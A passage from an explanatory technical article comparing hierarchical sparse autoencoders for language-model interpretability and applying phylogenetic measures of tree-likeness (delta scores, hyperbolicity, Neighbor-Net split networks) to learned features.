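Cao and colleagues built both conditions into an autoencoder called Tree SAE. Each feature has at most one assigned parent, and the autoencoder switches a child off whenever its parent is inactive, so coverage is always perfect. A loss like the Matryoshka one encourages parents to help reconstruct their children's concepts. In tests on GPT-2 small, Tree SAE had a larger share of parent-child pairs that met both conditions than the other autoencoders did, although some of its pairs still violated the reconstruction condition.

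The hierarchical sparse autoencoder (HSAE) by Luo and colleagues uses four separate dictionaries, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each feature in the three larger ones takes the most similar feature in the next smaller one as its parent. During training, a penalty pushes the parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's contributions:

penalty = ‖z_p d_p − Σ z_c d_c‖²

Here *z* is a feature's strength on the input. In the resulting trees, a feature for references to time branches into one for days and one for longer periods. The feature for days then branches into features for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day. A language model judged whether each pair of linked features really consisted of a broad feature and a more specific one. It accepted more pairs from these trees than from independently trained autoencoders that the researchers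 linked afterwards.

HSAE leaves the 20% of child features with the lowest similarity scores without a parent, a figure Luo and colleagues chose in advance. It assigns every other child exactly one parent, even if another candidate is almost as similar. A child can still be active when its parent is not. Luo and colleagues write that it is unclear whether such mismatches come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

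*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) also builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder's design, with features such as corgi and greyhound below dog. Grandien and colleagues trained this type of autoencoder on image models. The one trained on CLIP had 361 parents with 16 children each, as the design requires, but many of the children were more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

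All of these autoencoders would produce trees even from a model whose concepts often have two parents, so getting a tree from them is no more evidence that the model is tree-like than getting one from TREPAN.

Some features are also likely to have more than one parent. An autoencoder may learn a single feature for "red triangle", which belongs under both "red" and "triangle", much as the basic check in the loan network belongs under two inputs. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) developed Meta-SAEs, which split composite features like this one into more basic features.

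### Letting whole sets of parents compete

The Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE), which Shen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, allows each feature to have up to three parents or none. It judges each possible set of parents as a whole, because links that look good one at a time may be redundant together. The main measure is how much of the child's contribution the parents account for when added up:

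support(c, P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

The sum runs over the set of parents *P*, and E is the average over inputs on which the child is active. Suppose the child contributes (1, 1, 1) to the activations and two candidate parents contribute (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The child's squared length is 3. Either parent alone leaves a squared error of 2, for a support of 1/3. Together they leave a squared error of 1, for a higher support of 2/3. The remaining (0, 0, 1) is specific to the child.

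AG-SAE accepts a set of parents only if it meets four requirements:

- All the parents are active together on at least 40% of the inputs on which the child is active.
- The support exceeds a threshold that the researchers set using random and deliberately wrong parents.
- The support is at least 0.001 higher than that of every smaller set made from the same parents, including the empty set, and every rival set of the same size.
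- Adding the child to its parents gives a better reconstruction of the activations, so the child isn't just a copy.

The algorithm then goes through the accepted sets in order of support, assigning at most one to each child and skipping any that would create a loop. The graph guides further training of the features, and then the algorithm chooses all the parent sets again. It repeats this cycle until the features and the graph barely change.

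Shen and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 24 known features. Eight of these had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only when all its parents were.

| Autoencoder | Features recovered (of 24) | Correct: no parent (of 8) | Correct: one parent (of 8) | Correct: two parents (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 8 (by default) | 0 | 0 |
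| Matryoshka | 19 | 8 (by default) | 0 | 0 |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The ordinary and Matryoshka autoencoders produce no graph of their own, so they get credit only for the features that have no parents. Tree SAE and HSAE could not have found the sets of two parents, but they also missed six of the eight single parents. HSAE recovered 23 features but got most of the links wrong, so recovering features doesn't guarantee a correct hierarchy.

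The artificial data were easier than a language model's activations, because the 24 features had 24 dimensions and so didn't need superposition. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) packed 256 features into 64 dimensions and made some of them children of others. None of 200 ordinary autoencoders recovered the full set of features, even though their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Under the best setting tested, an average of 3.6% of the true features had a close match of their own. Plascencia used only a basic type of autoencoder, so newer types might do better. Still, when features are in superposition, researchers may be building hierarchies from directions that don't correspond to the model's own features.

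### One feature in four with a parent has several

Shen and colleagues then applied AG-SAE to layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Their four dictionaries were the same sizes as those in HSAE and had 30,720 features in total. All but two were active on some inputs.

| Position in the graph | Features | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated (no parents or children) | 19,912 | 64.82% |
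| Root (children but no parents) | 3,715 | 12.09% |
| One parent | 5,421 | 17.65% |
| Two or three parents | 1,670 | 5.44% |

Of the 7,091 features with at least one parent, 23.55% have more than one. Turning the graph into a set of trees would require deleting 2,101 of its 9,192 links, or about 23%. The share of features with several parents was similar (24.82%) on biomedical texts and higher (32.81%) in a different model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base.

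One of the features responds to the word "appellant" in texts about lawsuits. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to words such as "appeal" and "appellant" (including "appeal" outside the law), and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit. In a test on about 4.9 million word fragments, the child was active on 484, and all three parents were active on 442 of those. The three parents were active together on only 448 fragments, so the child was active on 98.66% of these. By contrast, it was active on at most 38.44% of the fragments on which any given parent was active. The child therefore behaves much like an AND of its parents, as *p* does in the loan network.

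Shen and colleagues also fitted a weight for each parent, then measured how well different sets of parents predict the child's contribution on new text, where a score of 1 would be perfect. All three parents together scored 0.5497, the best pair 0.4543 and the best single parent 0.2452. The best other set of three that they tried scored 0.4627. A tree would have to keep only one parent, which would lose more than half of the predictive power. The full set still leaves about 45% of the child's contribution unexplained, and they chose this example because its vocabulary is easy to interpret.

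### How much the numbers depend on the method

The 23.55% is a share of only the features that have a parent, and almost two thirds of the active features have no links at all. Gemma's features therefore don't form one large connected structure, tree-like or otherwise. Some of the isolated features might have parents that the search missed, since it covered only 24 candidates for each child.

The thresholds also affect the count, in different directions. The parents have to be active for only 40% of the child's activations, which is far looser than the idea that a child is active only when its parents are. A stricter threshold would probably eliminate more of the larger sets than of the smaller ones, because all the parents in a set have to be active at once. An additional parent also has to raise the support by only 0.001. But the limit of three parents excludes any larger set.

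Training could have created some of the structure, because AG-SAE adjusts its features to fit the graph it has already chosen. This adjustment more than doubled the number of features with a parent, from 3,125 in the first graph to 7,091 in the last. But the share with several parents was already 25% in the first graph, before any adjustment, so the adjustment did not produce the high share.

Only 0.33% of the links connect features in the same dictionary. Each dictionary reconstructs the activations on its own, so nearly every link connects two different descriptions of the same activations. About 28% of the links go from a parent in a larger dictionary to a child in a smaller one, although larger dictionaries usually contain the more specific features. Links between dictionaries may still reflect real relations between concepts, but they don't show how the features within any one dictionary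 are related.

Shen and colleagues tested samples of the links to see whether the full set of parents predicts the child better than rival sets on new text, whether the child adds information beyond its parents, and whether the relation makes sense. About 65% of the features with two or three parents passed all three tests, versus about 74% of those with one. Counting only the relations that pass still leaves roughly 21% of the remaining children with several parents, so the finding doesn't depend on the doubtful cases.

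The check on meaning is the weakest of the three, because a language model both wrote the feature descriptions and judged whether they fit together. For sets of several parents, it was given only these descriptions and no example texts. A description can make a feature seem clearer than it is, as Luo and colleagues note about the labels in their own trees.

AG-SAE did far better than the other methods in these tests, but its developers designed the comparison and trained all the models it was compared with. Of the links from Tree SAE, 18.75% passed all three tests, compared with 22.38% of the links from a tree based on a Matryoshka autoencoder. Cao and colleagues found that Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka tree on GPT-2 small, using their own criteria. Both results may be correct for the models and measures used, but they make it hard to say which method gives the most accurate hierarchy.

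The rival methods' results show why a simple count of parents is unreliable. When Shen and colleagues linked the features of ordinary autoencoders one pair at a time, the parents passed the prediction test in 71.50% of cases with one parent but only 32.63% of cases with several. The 892 additional links in the graphs by Grandien and colleagues also came from comparing features in pairs, so many of them might fail a test of whole parent sets.

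### Links within a single layer

All the links in the Gemma graph connect features of the same layer. The autoencoder calculates the strengths of the "appellant" feature and its three parents directly from the same layer activations. As with "tennis" and "tennis racket", the graph doesn't show whether the model computed one feature from the others or whether earlier layers produced all four at once. A feature with several parents is therefore reticulation in the taxonomy, but the computation may or may not involve merging.

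Shen and colleagues intervened on individual features. For each letter of the alphabet, they found the feature that best indicates that a word begins with that letter. Removing it lowered the model's score for the letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for features from an ordinary autoencoder, and adding it where it was absent also had a larger effect. These experiments show that the features influence the output but don't test the links between features.

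Testing whether the links are steps in the computation would require more than one layer. A researcher would have to find the three parents of "appellant" in an earlier layer, switch each one off, and measure whether the "appellant" feature in layer 13 becomes weaker.

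## Measuring tree-likeness from distances

To count a feature's parents, researchers must decide which features are linked, and the count depends on the thresholds they choose. Evolutionary biologists often start instead with a table of distances, such as the number of differences between each pair of DNA sequences. They calculate how far the table is from fitting a tree, without choosing a tree or any links in advance. The calculation works for any items with distances between them, so researchers have also applied it to languages, images and the internal states of neural networks.

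### The four-point condition

A set of distances is a tree metric if some tree has paths of exactly those lengths between its leaves. This is less restrictive than a dendrogram because the branches can have different lengths. In the earlier example, A and B are 4 apart, A and C are 6 apart, and B and C are 8 apart. No dendrogram can match these distances, but a tree with one central node and branches of length 1 to A, 3 to B and 5 to C reproduces them exactly. The distances among any three items fit a tree of this kind, so only sets of four or more items can fail to fit a tree.

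Four items, called a quartet, can be split into two pairs in three ways. The sum for each split is the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. The quartet meets the four-point condition if the two largest sums are equal.

Suppose a tree joins A and B at one end of a middle branch and C and D at the other end. The middle branch has length 2 and the four outer branches have length 1. Then A and B are 2 apart, C and D are 2 apart, and all other distances are 4:

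- AB + CD = 2 + 2 = 4
- AC + BD = 4 + 4 = 8
- AD + BC = 4 + 4 = 8

The two largest sums would be equal whatever the branch lengths. The paths from A to C and from B to D each cross the middle branch, and together they use every outer branch once. The same is true of the paths from A to D and from B to C. The paths from A to B and from C to D also use every outer branch once, but they don't cross the middle branch, so their sum is smaller by twice that branch's length.

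Conversely, if every quartet in a table satisfies the condition, the whole table fits a tree. *Distributions of metric n-point invariants and applications to molecular evolution* (Bleher, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to study virus genomes and shows how the common measures of tree-likeness are related.

### Three scores for a quartet

Call the three sums *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, from largest to smallest. The three main scores are:

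- delta score = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ − m₃), or 0 if all three sums are equal
- Q-residual = (m₁ − m₂)², after rescaling all distances so that their average is 1
- hyperbolicity = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

Each is 0 if the quartet fits a tree. Researchers usually divide hyperbolicity by the diameter, the largest distance in the data, to get the relative hyperbolicity.

Suppose that A, B, C and D are DNA sequences, and that three quarters of each sequence evolved along the tree above. The other quarter evolved along a tree of the same size that groups B with C and A with D. Averaged over the whole sequence, the distance between A and B is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, and so is the distance between C and D. B and C are 3.5 apart, as are A and D, while the other two distances remain 4. The sums are now 5, 7 and 8.

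| Share of each tree | Sums | Delta score | Q-residual | Hyperbolicity / diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75:25 | 5, 7, 8 | 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 50:50 | 6, 6, 8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

In this example, the delta score is the weaker tree's share divided by the stronger tree's share, or 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Wichmann and Rama (2018), in *Jackknifing the Black Sheep*, describe the score geometrically. A quartet that doesn't fit a tree can be drawn as a box with a branch at each corner, and delta is the length of the box's shorter side divided by that of its longer side. Here the sides are 0.5 and 1.5. (Split networks extend such drawings to larger sets of items.)

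All three scores start from the gap between the two largest sums. Bleher and colleagues show that the scores differ mainly in what they compare the gap with. The delta score uses how strongly the quartet supports its best grouping, the Q-residual uses the average distance in the data, and relative hyperbolicity uses the largest distance.

The delta score is unstable when there is hardly any grouping to find, because its denominator is then close to zero. Suppose all six distances in a quartet are 4, which fits a star tree, where every leaf hangs from one central node. If a measurement error raises the distance between A and C to 4.01, the sums become 8, 8 and 8.01, and the delta score jumps from 0 to 1, while the Q-residual is only about 0.000006. If the error lowers the distance to 3.99, the delta score stays at 0. Bleher and colleagues point out this instability. It is a serious concern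 for learned features because many distances in high-dimensional spaces are nearly equal.

Relative hyperbolicity has a different weakness, because a single remote item can make the data look more tree-like. Adding an item E to the 75:25 example, at distance 40 from each of the others, leaves the conflict among A, B, C and D unchanged. But it raises the diameter from 4 to 40, so the largest relative hyperbolicity falls from 0.125 to 0.0125.

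### Finding an item with two parents

*δ Plots* (Holland, Huber and colleagues, 2002) introduced the delta score to check data before building a tree. A δ plot is a histogram of the scores of all the quartets. Each item also gets a score, the average over the quartets that contain it, to show biologists which items conflict most with a tree. Removing items according to this ranking made the estimated trees more accurate.

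They also simulated recombinant sequences, which inherit some stretches of DNA from one parent and the rest from another. The method could pick out a single recombinant sequence from the distances alone if its parents were different enough from each other and the mixture was not strongly skewed towards one tree. The quartet example suggests why a strong skew is a problem. If 95% of each sequence followed one tree and 5% the other, the delta score would be only about 0.05, which noise could easily hide.

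A feature with two parents might also produce high scores, but only under similar conditions. If it depends almost entirely on one parent, or if its parents are nearly the same, its distances may look like those of a feature with one parent. High scores can also have causes other than recombination. Holland and colleagues list parallel evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently, among the processes that disturb the tree pattern.

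### Languages that borrow from one another

Linguists face the same question because languages can inherit words from an ancestor or borrow them from neighbours. *On the shape and fabric of human history* (Gray, Bryant and Greenhill, 2010) first tested the scores on Sranan, a creole that enslaved Africans developed in Surinam. Surinam began as an English colony and has had Dutch as its official language since 1667, so Sranan has words from both languages. When its basic vocabulary was compared with that of 11 Germanic languages, Sranan had the highest delta score (0.29, against an average of 0.23) and the highest Q-residual (0.05, against an average of 0.03).

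They then compared Polynesian languages with Indo-European ones, a family that includes most languages of Europe and many in South Asia. The Polynesian languages were less tree-like. Their vocabulary had an average delta score of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Indo-European, and the Q-residuals were 0.02 and 0.002. One might expect the opposite, since people settled the Polynesian islands only within the last 3,000 years and wide stretches of ocean separate them.

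Gray and colleagues suggest that skilled navigators kept the islands in contact. They also point to dialect chains, groups of neighbouring dialects that share some new words before they split into separate languages. Such a history spreads conflict over the whole family instead of concentrating it in a few hybrid languages. The scores for individual Polynesian languages fit this account, because no language stands out as the main source of conflict.

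A score also has to be judged against others from the same language family. Sranan's 0.29 made it stand out among the Germanic languages, but all 38 Polynesian languages scored higher. Hawaiian scored only 0.33, one of the lowest values in its family, even though it has a mixed history. The first settlers of Hawaii probably came from the Marquesas Islands, and later contact with Tahiti influenced the language. Marquesan and Tahitian are closely related, so they may be too similar for the method to detect the mixture.

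The delta score also depends on the data used to calculate the distances. Gray and colleagues compared distances based on basic vocabulary with distances based on structural features, such as word order and the number of consonants. For the same 20 Indo-European languages, the score was 0.21 with vocabulary and 0.40 with structural features. For 20 languages from Austronesian, the family that includes the Polynesian languages, it rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Speakers seem to adopt structural features from neighbouring languages more readily than basic words.

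Gray and colleagues tried several tests of whether a score is statistically significant, including bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many resampled or simulated data sets. None was powerful and robust enough, so they used the scores only as indicators and set no threshold for calling data tree-like.

### Which score is better?

Researchers disagree about whether to use the delta score or the Q-residual. Gray and colleagues prefer the Q-residual because, in their experience, dividing by *m*₁ − *m*₃ hides part of the signal. Their own results show that the choice can reverse a ranking:

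| Data | Average delta score | Average Q-residual |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of Sranan and 11 Germanic languages | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Polynesian vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Functional details of Pacific canoes | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Symbolic details of Pacific canoes | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The Polynesian vocabulary is much less tree-like than the Germanic by delta score, but more tree-like by Q-residual, where lower values mean more tree-like. The two measures also give opposite results for the canoes, with the functional details less tree-like than the symbolic ones by delta score but more tree-like by Q-residual.

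Wichmann, Holman and colleagues (2011) compared language families around the world using standard word lists in *Correlates of Reticulation in Linguistic Phylogenies*. They reached the opposite conclusion about the two scores, judging delta the more adequate measure of reticulation. Families with lower delta scores tended to have distances that agreed better with experts' classifications (the rank correlation between delta and one measure of agreement was −0.598). Neither a family's size nor its age correlated significantly with delta. Of the five properties they tested, only a language's isolation within its family did. They suggest that the extinction of close relatives can leave a language's position unclear.

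That finding suggests that a learned feature may get a high score because the autoencoder missed several of its close relatives, rather than because it has several parents.

A low delta score also doesn't guarantee that a particular tree is correct. Of the 1,137 Austronesian word lists that Wichmann and Rama examined, 139 had a delta score no higher than average, yet removing any one of them improved the family's agreement with the expert classification. The distances for these languages were fairly tree-like, but they supported a different tree from the experts' one. Wichmann and Rama suspect that the experts' tree is wrong in some cases. Likewise, low delta scores for the distances between a network's features would show that some tree fits them reasonably well, but not that the tree built by a particular autoencoder is the right one.

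The scores measure somewhat different things, so it makes sense to report at least two. Delta measures how evenly a quartet's distances support two conflicting groupings, even if the support for both is weak. The Q-residual and hyperbolicity measure how large the conflict is compared with distances elsewhere in the data. A high delta score with a tiny Q-residual may mean that the items have no clear grouping.

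### From quartets to whole data sets

Researchers can combine the scores of a data set's many quartets by taking the average or the maximum. Mathematicians usually define hyperbolicity as the maximum. Yim and Gilbert (2024) point out in *Fitting trees to ℓ1-hyperbolic distances* that the maximum can't distinguish a large tree with one loop from a loop on its own. The average distinguishes them because most quartets in the large tree satisfy the four-point condition.

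Both versions limit how badly the best tree can fit. By a classical theorem of Mikhael Gromov, there is always a tree that satisfies

largest error ≤ 2 × ⌈log₂(n − 2)⌉ × maximum hyperbolicity

where *n* is the number of items and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 100 items, the error in any distance is at most 14 times the maximum hyperbolicity. Yim and Gilbert proved a similar result for the average, but its limit grows much faster. For 100 items, the average error per distance could be as large as about 253 times the average hyperbolicity. Small average departures therefore don't guarantee a good tree when there are many items. It is safer to fit a tree and measure its error directly. When Yim and Gilbert did this for data sets that researchers commonly use as examples of hierarchical data, many turned out to be far from tree-like.

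Large data sets also have too many quartets to check them all. Paradis warns in *delta.plot*, the manual page for a widely used program, that computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of items. The 38 Polynesian languages have 73,815 quartets, while the 30,718 active features in the graph that Shen and colleagues built for Gemma would have about 37 quadrillion. But a random sample is enough to estimate the average delta score. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 quartets gives a standard error of at most 0.005.

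Bleher and colleagues sampled quartets from about five million SARS-CoV-2 genomes, because the full table of distances would have taken up several terabytes. The share of quartets that violated the four-point condition rose from about 2% early in the pandemic to 45% towards its end. Recombination, which gives a lineage two parents, is only part of the explanation, because a single mutation that arises independently in two lineages can also cause a violation. A stronger kind of conflict, in which the four genomes form a loop, appeared in fewer than one quartet in a thousand. The 45% figure therefore doesn't imply that almost half of the lineages have two parents.

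### Distances between a network's inputs

Researchers have already calculated hyperbolicity inside neural networks, but mostly for the vectors that a network assigns to its inputs. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, did this for three image classifiers. They ran pictures from four collections through the networks, took the vectors that the networks produced for them, and measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distances between the vectors. Each result was an average over ten samples of 1,000 pictures. They used the maximum hyperbolicity and doubled it, so that their scale runs from 0 to 1:

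relative hyperbolicity = 2 × maximum hyperbolicity / diameter

The results for image data ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, compared with 0 for a random tree and 0.97 for points on a sphere. Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that image data are strongly hyperbolic, meaning close to tree-like, because their scores were much closer to 0 than to 1.

That comparison makes the networks look too tree-like, because straight-line distances can't come near 1 on this scale. Their highest possible value occurs when four points form a square. If the sides are 1, the diagonals are about 1.414, so the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83. The hyperbolicity is 0.414 and the diameter is 1.414, which gives 0.293, or 0.586 after doubling. The image networks' results therefore lie between 29% and 44% of the possible maximum. The sphere could score higher because its distances are measured along its surface.

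Khrulkov and colleagues took their results as a reason to place images in hyperbolic space, a curved space with room for branching structures. They hoped that ambiguous images would end up near the centre and clear ones near the edge. *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning* (2023) reports that in high-dimensional hyperbolic spaces the images instead ended up as far from the centre as the method allowed. According to that paper, hyperbolic space had seemed much better than ordinary space partly because earlier benchmarks lacked a proper comparison.

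The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) cites hyperbolicity values of about 0.08 to 0.12 for the vectors that represent word fragments in language models. It presents these values as evidence that hyperbolic geometry suits such models.

The most extensive measurements come from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They studied ten models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts were mathematics problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval), sentences with ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 quartets from the vectors of all the word fragments in the prompt and calculated hyperbolicity divided by diameter, which gave 818,904 measurements in total.

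The table shows some of the medians. Lower values are supposed to mean more tree-like distances.

| Data set | Qwen2.5-7B, input layer | Qwen2.5-7B, middle layers | Qwen2.5-7B, last layer | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, last layer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 | 0.438 | 0.448 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 | 0.484 | 0.445 |
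| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.472 | 0.405 |

The values were lower in the last layer than in the middle layers for every combination of model and data set. They depended heavily on a model's training and little on its size. On programming tasks, the Qwen model specialized for code scored 0.438 and the base model 0.676. Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent many competing relations between words, which the last layer compresses into the information used for the next prediction. They note that their measurements don't establish this explanation.

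Prompt length did not explain the differences between data sets and models. The gap between the two Qwen models also appeared in code that the models wrote themselves and persisted with other ways of calculating distance. A test on a model with random weights suggested that the results depend partly on what models learn, but it covered only one architecture, one set of random weights and two data sets.

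A more basic problem is that the values Yang and colleagues published can't be the relative hyperbolicity their paper defines. They define it without doubling and use straight-line distances, so no value should exceed 0.293, but every median in their tables does. Even with doubling, the limit would be 0.586, well below the reported values of 0.995 and 0.996. For any other choice of distances, the triangle inequality (no detour is shorter than the direct route) would still keep the undoubled score at or below 0.5. The differences between layers and models may reflect some real regularity, but it isn't clear that a lower value means a more tree-like arrangement.

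In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) examined how closely the distances between whole models resemble distances on a tree. They calculated the distances from 32 language models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. GPT-2, from 2019, is a remote item like E in the earlier example. Its average distance from the other models was 88.5, whereas the closest two models were 6.8 apart. Dividing by the largest distance would therefore make any conflict among the other models look smaller.

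### Why distances between inputs don't reveal the computation

The distances measured by Khrulkov and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues show how a layer arranges images or word fragments, but not which features the network computes from which others. In the loan network from earlier, for example, we can describe each of the 16 possible applicants by the values of *f* and *g*. Every applicant then lands on one of three points, (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), because *f* and *g* are never both 1. Three points always fit a tree, and adding more applicants at the same points doesn't change that. Every quartet of applicants therefore has a delta score of 0, even though the network uses the basic check *p* in two later steps and its paths merge at the output.

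Conversely, a tree-shaped computation can just as easily have inputs whose distances are not tree-like. A network that only computes *x*₁ AND *x*₂ has a tree-shaped computation, with two inputs and one result. But its four possible input pairs, plotted by the values of *x*₁ and *x*₂, form a square, which has a delta score of 1, the highest possible.

### Possible distances between features

Studying relations between features requires a table of distances between features. No published study appears to have calculated delta scores for a model's learned features, so this use is still a proposal. It would require choosing a distance, and there are at least three candidates.

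One way to measure the distance between two features is the angle between their directions, which shows how similarly the network represents them. Suppose an autoencoder has features for corgis, greyhounds, Siamese cats and Persian cats. Each feature's direction is the sum of a "dog" or "cat" direction and a breed direction, and these component directions all have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Two features for the same animal are then 60° apart, while a dog feature and a cat feature are 90° apart. The four features can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives 120°, 180° and 180°. The two largest sums are equal, so the delta score is 0.

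Features for red triangles, red squares, blue squares and blue triangles might each be the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. Two features that share a colour or a shape are then 60° apart, and two that share neither are 90° apart. The three sums are 120°, 120° and 180°, so the delta score is 1. These features can be grouped equally well by colour or by shape, but a tree can represent only one of these groupings. In this idealized case, the delta score correctly indicates that each feature has two parents.

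However, most pairs of features in a real dictionary are probably unrelated and close to 90° apart. For any four such features, the three sums would be nearly equal, which makes the delta score unstable. A test would have to focus on groups of related features, or at least report the Q-residual as well.

Another candidate is co-activation, which measures how often features are active on the same inputs. A standard way to turn it into a distance is the Jaccard distance:

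d(a, b) = 1 − (inputs on which both are active) / (inputs on which at least one is active)

This distance can give a different answer for the same features. If every picture contains one coloured shape, no two of the four colour-and-shape features are ever active together. All the distances are then 1, which fits a star tree, and the delta score is 0. The low score here means only that the distances contain no grouping.

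Co-activation also works poorly for comparing a broad feature with a narrow one. In the earlier example, "tennis" was a strong candidate for the parent of "tennis racket" because it was active on 190 of that feature's 200 images. If "tennis" is active on 2,000 images in total, at least one of the two features is active on 2,010. The Jaccard distance is then 1 − 190/2,010, or about 0.91, so the features appear almost unrelated.

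Feature absorption would make the two distances even less consistent. When an autoencoder's "Lily" feature absorbs the direction for female names, the angle between the "Lily" and female-name features shrinks from 90° to 45°. But the female-name feature also stops activating on "Lily", so the Jaccard distance between the two features rises to 1.

The remaining candidate compares causal effects. A researcher would switch off one feature at a time, record how the model's outputs change over many inputs, and treat two features as close if switching off either one has similar effects. Unlike angles and co-activation, this distance comes from interventions, so it reflects what the features do. However, it doesn't measure whether one feature feeds into the other.

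In the loan network, let the distance between two parts be the number of inputs on which switching off one changes the answer but switching off the other does not. Switching off *x*₁, *x*₂ or *p* changes the answer for the same two inputs. Switching off *x*₃ or *f* changes it for two inputs, one of which is also affected by *p*. Switching off *x*₄ or *g* changes it for six other inputs. *p* and *f* are therefore 2 apart, and each is 8 away from *g*. The seven parts have only three patterns of effects, and three points always fit a tree, so every quartet of these parts has a delta score of 0, even though *p* feeds both *f* and *g*.

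To find the reuse, a researcher would have to switch off *p* and measure *f* and *g* separately. This would also show that changing *p* affects *f* but not the reverse, which a table of distances can't record because it has only one number for each pair.

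## Split networks and tests for reticulation

A delta score measures how badly distances fit a tree, but it doesn't show which groupings conflict. Biologists draw split networks to see these conflicts and use other tests to find out whether lineages actually mixed. No published study appears to have drawn a split network of a model's learned features.

### Compatible splits

A split divides a set of items into two groups. Every branch of a tree defines one, because cutting the branch separates the items at one end from those at the other. A tree is therefore equivalent to a list of splits, each weighted by the length of its branch.

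Two splits are compatible if they can belong to the same tree. *The Neighbor-Net Algorithm* (Levy and Pachter, 2011) states that two splits A|B and A′|B′ are compatible exactly when at least one of the four overlaps (A with A′, A with B′, B with A′, B with B′) is empty. Among features for two breeds of dog and two breeds of cat, the split between dogs and cats is compatible with the split between corgis and everything else, because the corgi side and the cat side share no features. For the red and blue triangles and squares, the split by colour and the split by shape are incompatible, because all four combinations occur.

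If every pair of splits in a set is compatible, the whole set forms a tree. To see why, choose any item *r* and, for each split, take the group of items on the side without *r*. For any two splits, the sides containing *r* overlap, so the empty overlap must be one of the other three. The two groups are therefore either disjoint or nested. Any two groups that contain the same smaller group must be nested, so each group has a single smallest group around it, which is its only parent in the tree.

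### The sides of a box

In the last section's example, three quarters of each DNA sequence followed one tree and the rest followed another. The pair sums were 5 for AB|CD, 7 for BC|AD and 8 for AC|BD. The weight of each split is half the gap between its own sum and the largest one:

weight of AB|CD = (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5

weight of BC|AD = (8 − 7) / 2 = 0.5

AC|BD gets a weight of 0. The other two splits are incompatible, so no tree can show both, but a split network can show them as a rectangle. The two long sides, each of length 1.5, represent AB|CD, and cutting both separates A and B from C and D. The short sides represent BC|AD in the same way. A branch of length 1 connects each item to its own corner.

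The distance between two items is the length of the shortest path between them in the network. The path from A to B follows one short side and two outer branches, for a total of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. The path from A to C also follows a long side, for a total of 4. All six path lengths match the original distances exactly. The delta score of 1/3 is the ratio of the short side to the long side.

The box's sides also reflect the mixture. They are 75% and 25% as long as the middle branch, which had length 2 in both trees. The colour-and-shape features, whose sums were 120°, 120° and 180°, form a square with sides of 30° and outer branches of 15°.

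A box like this can reproduce any distances among four items that obey the triangle inequality, so the lengths of its sides are informative here, but a perfect fit is not.

A split network extends the box to larger sets by drawing each split as a band of parallel edges. If all the splits are compatible, every band is a single edge and the network is a tree.

### How Neighbor-Net works

Twenty items have 524,287 possible splits, so a method has to choose which ones to consider. The most popular method is Neighbor-Net, which Bryant and Moulton (2004) introduced in *Neighbor-Net*. They based it on neighbor-joining, which builds a tree by repeatedly choosing two items and merging them into one. It chooses the pair with the lowest value of

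Q(i, j) = (m − 2) · d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where *m* is the number of items left and *R* is an item's total distance from all the others. The formula favours pairs that are close to each other and far from everything else.

Neighbor-Net uses nearly the same formula but delays the merging:

1. It links the chosen pair as neighbours and keeps both items.
2. Once an item has two neighbours, it replaces the three linked items with two new ones. The distances of the new items are weighted averages of the old distances, and the middle item contributes to both. That item can therefore belong to two overlapping groups, one with each neighbour.
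3. It continues until a single chain links all the items, then closes the chain into a circle.
4. It lists every split that one straight cut through the circle could make.
5. It gives these splits the weights, none of them negative, that minimize the sum of squared differences between the original distances and the distances in the network.
6. It draws the network.

In the quartet, every item has a total distance of 10, so Q for any pair is twice the distance between its items minus 20. The pairs AB and CD tie for the lowest value, −15. The method links each pair, then joins the two pairs at B and C or at A and D, which are closer together than A and C or B and D. Either choice gives the circular order A, B, C, D. This order allows six cuts: one for each single item, one for AB|CD and one for BC|AD. The least-squares step then recovers the weights of the box.

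Bryant and Moulton warn against allowing negative split weights and then deleting the splits that have them, because the remaining weights are often far too large and the network contains many unnecessary splits.

### What Neighbor-Net guarantees and what it misses

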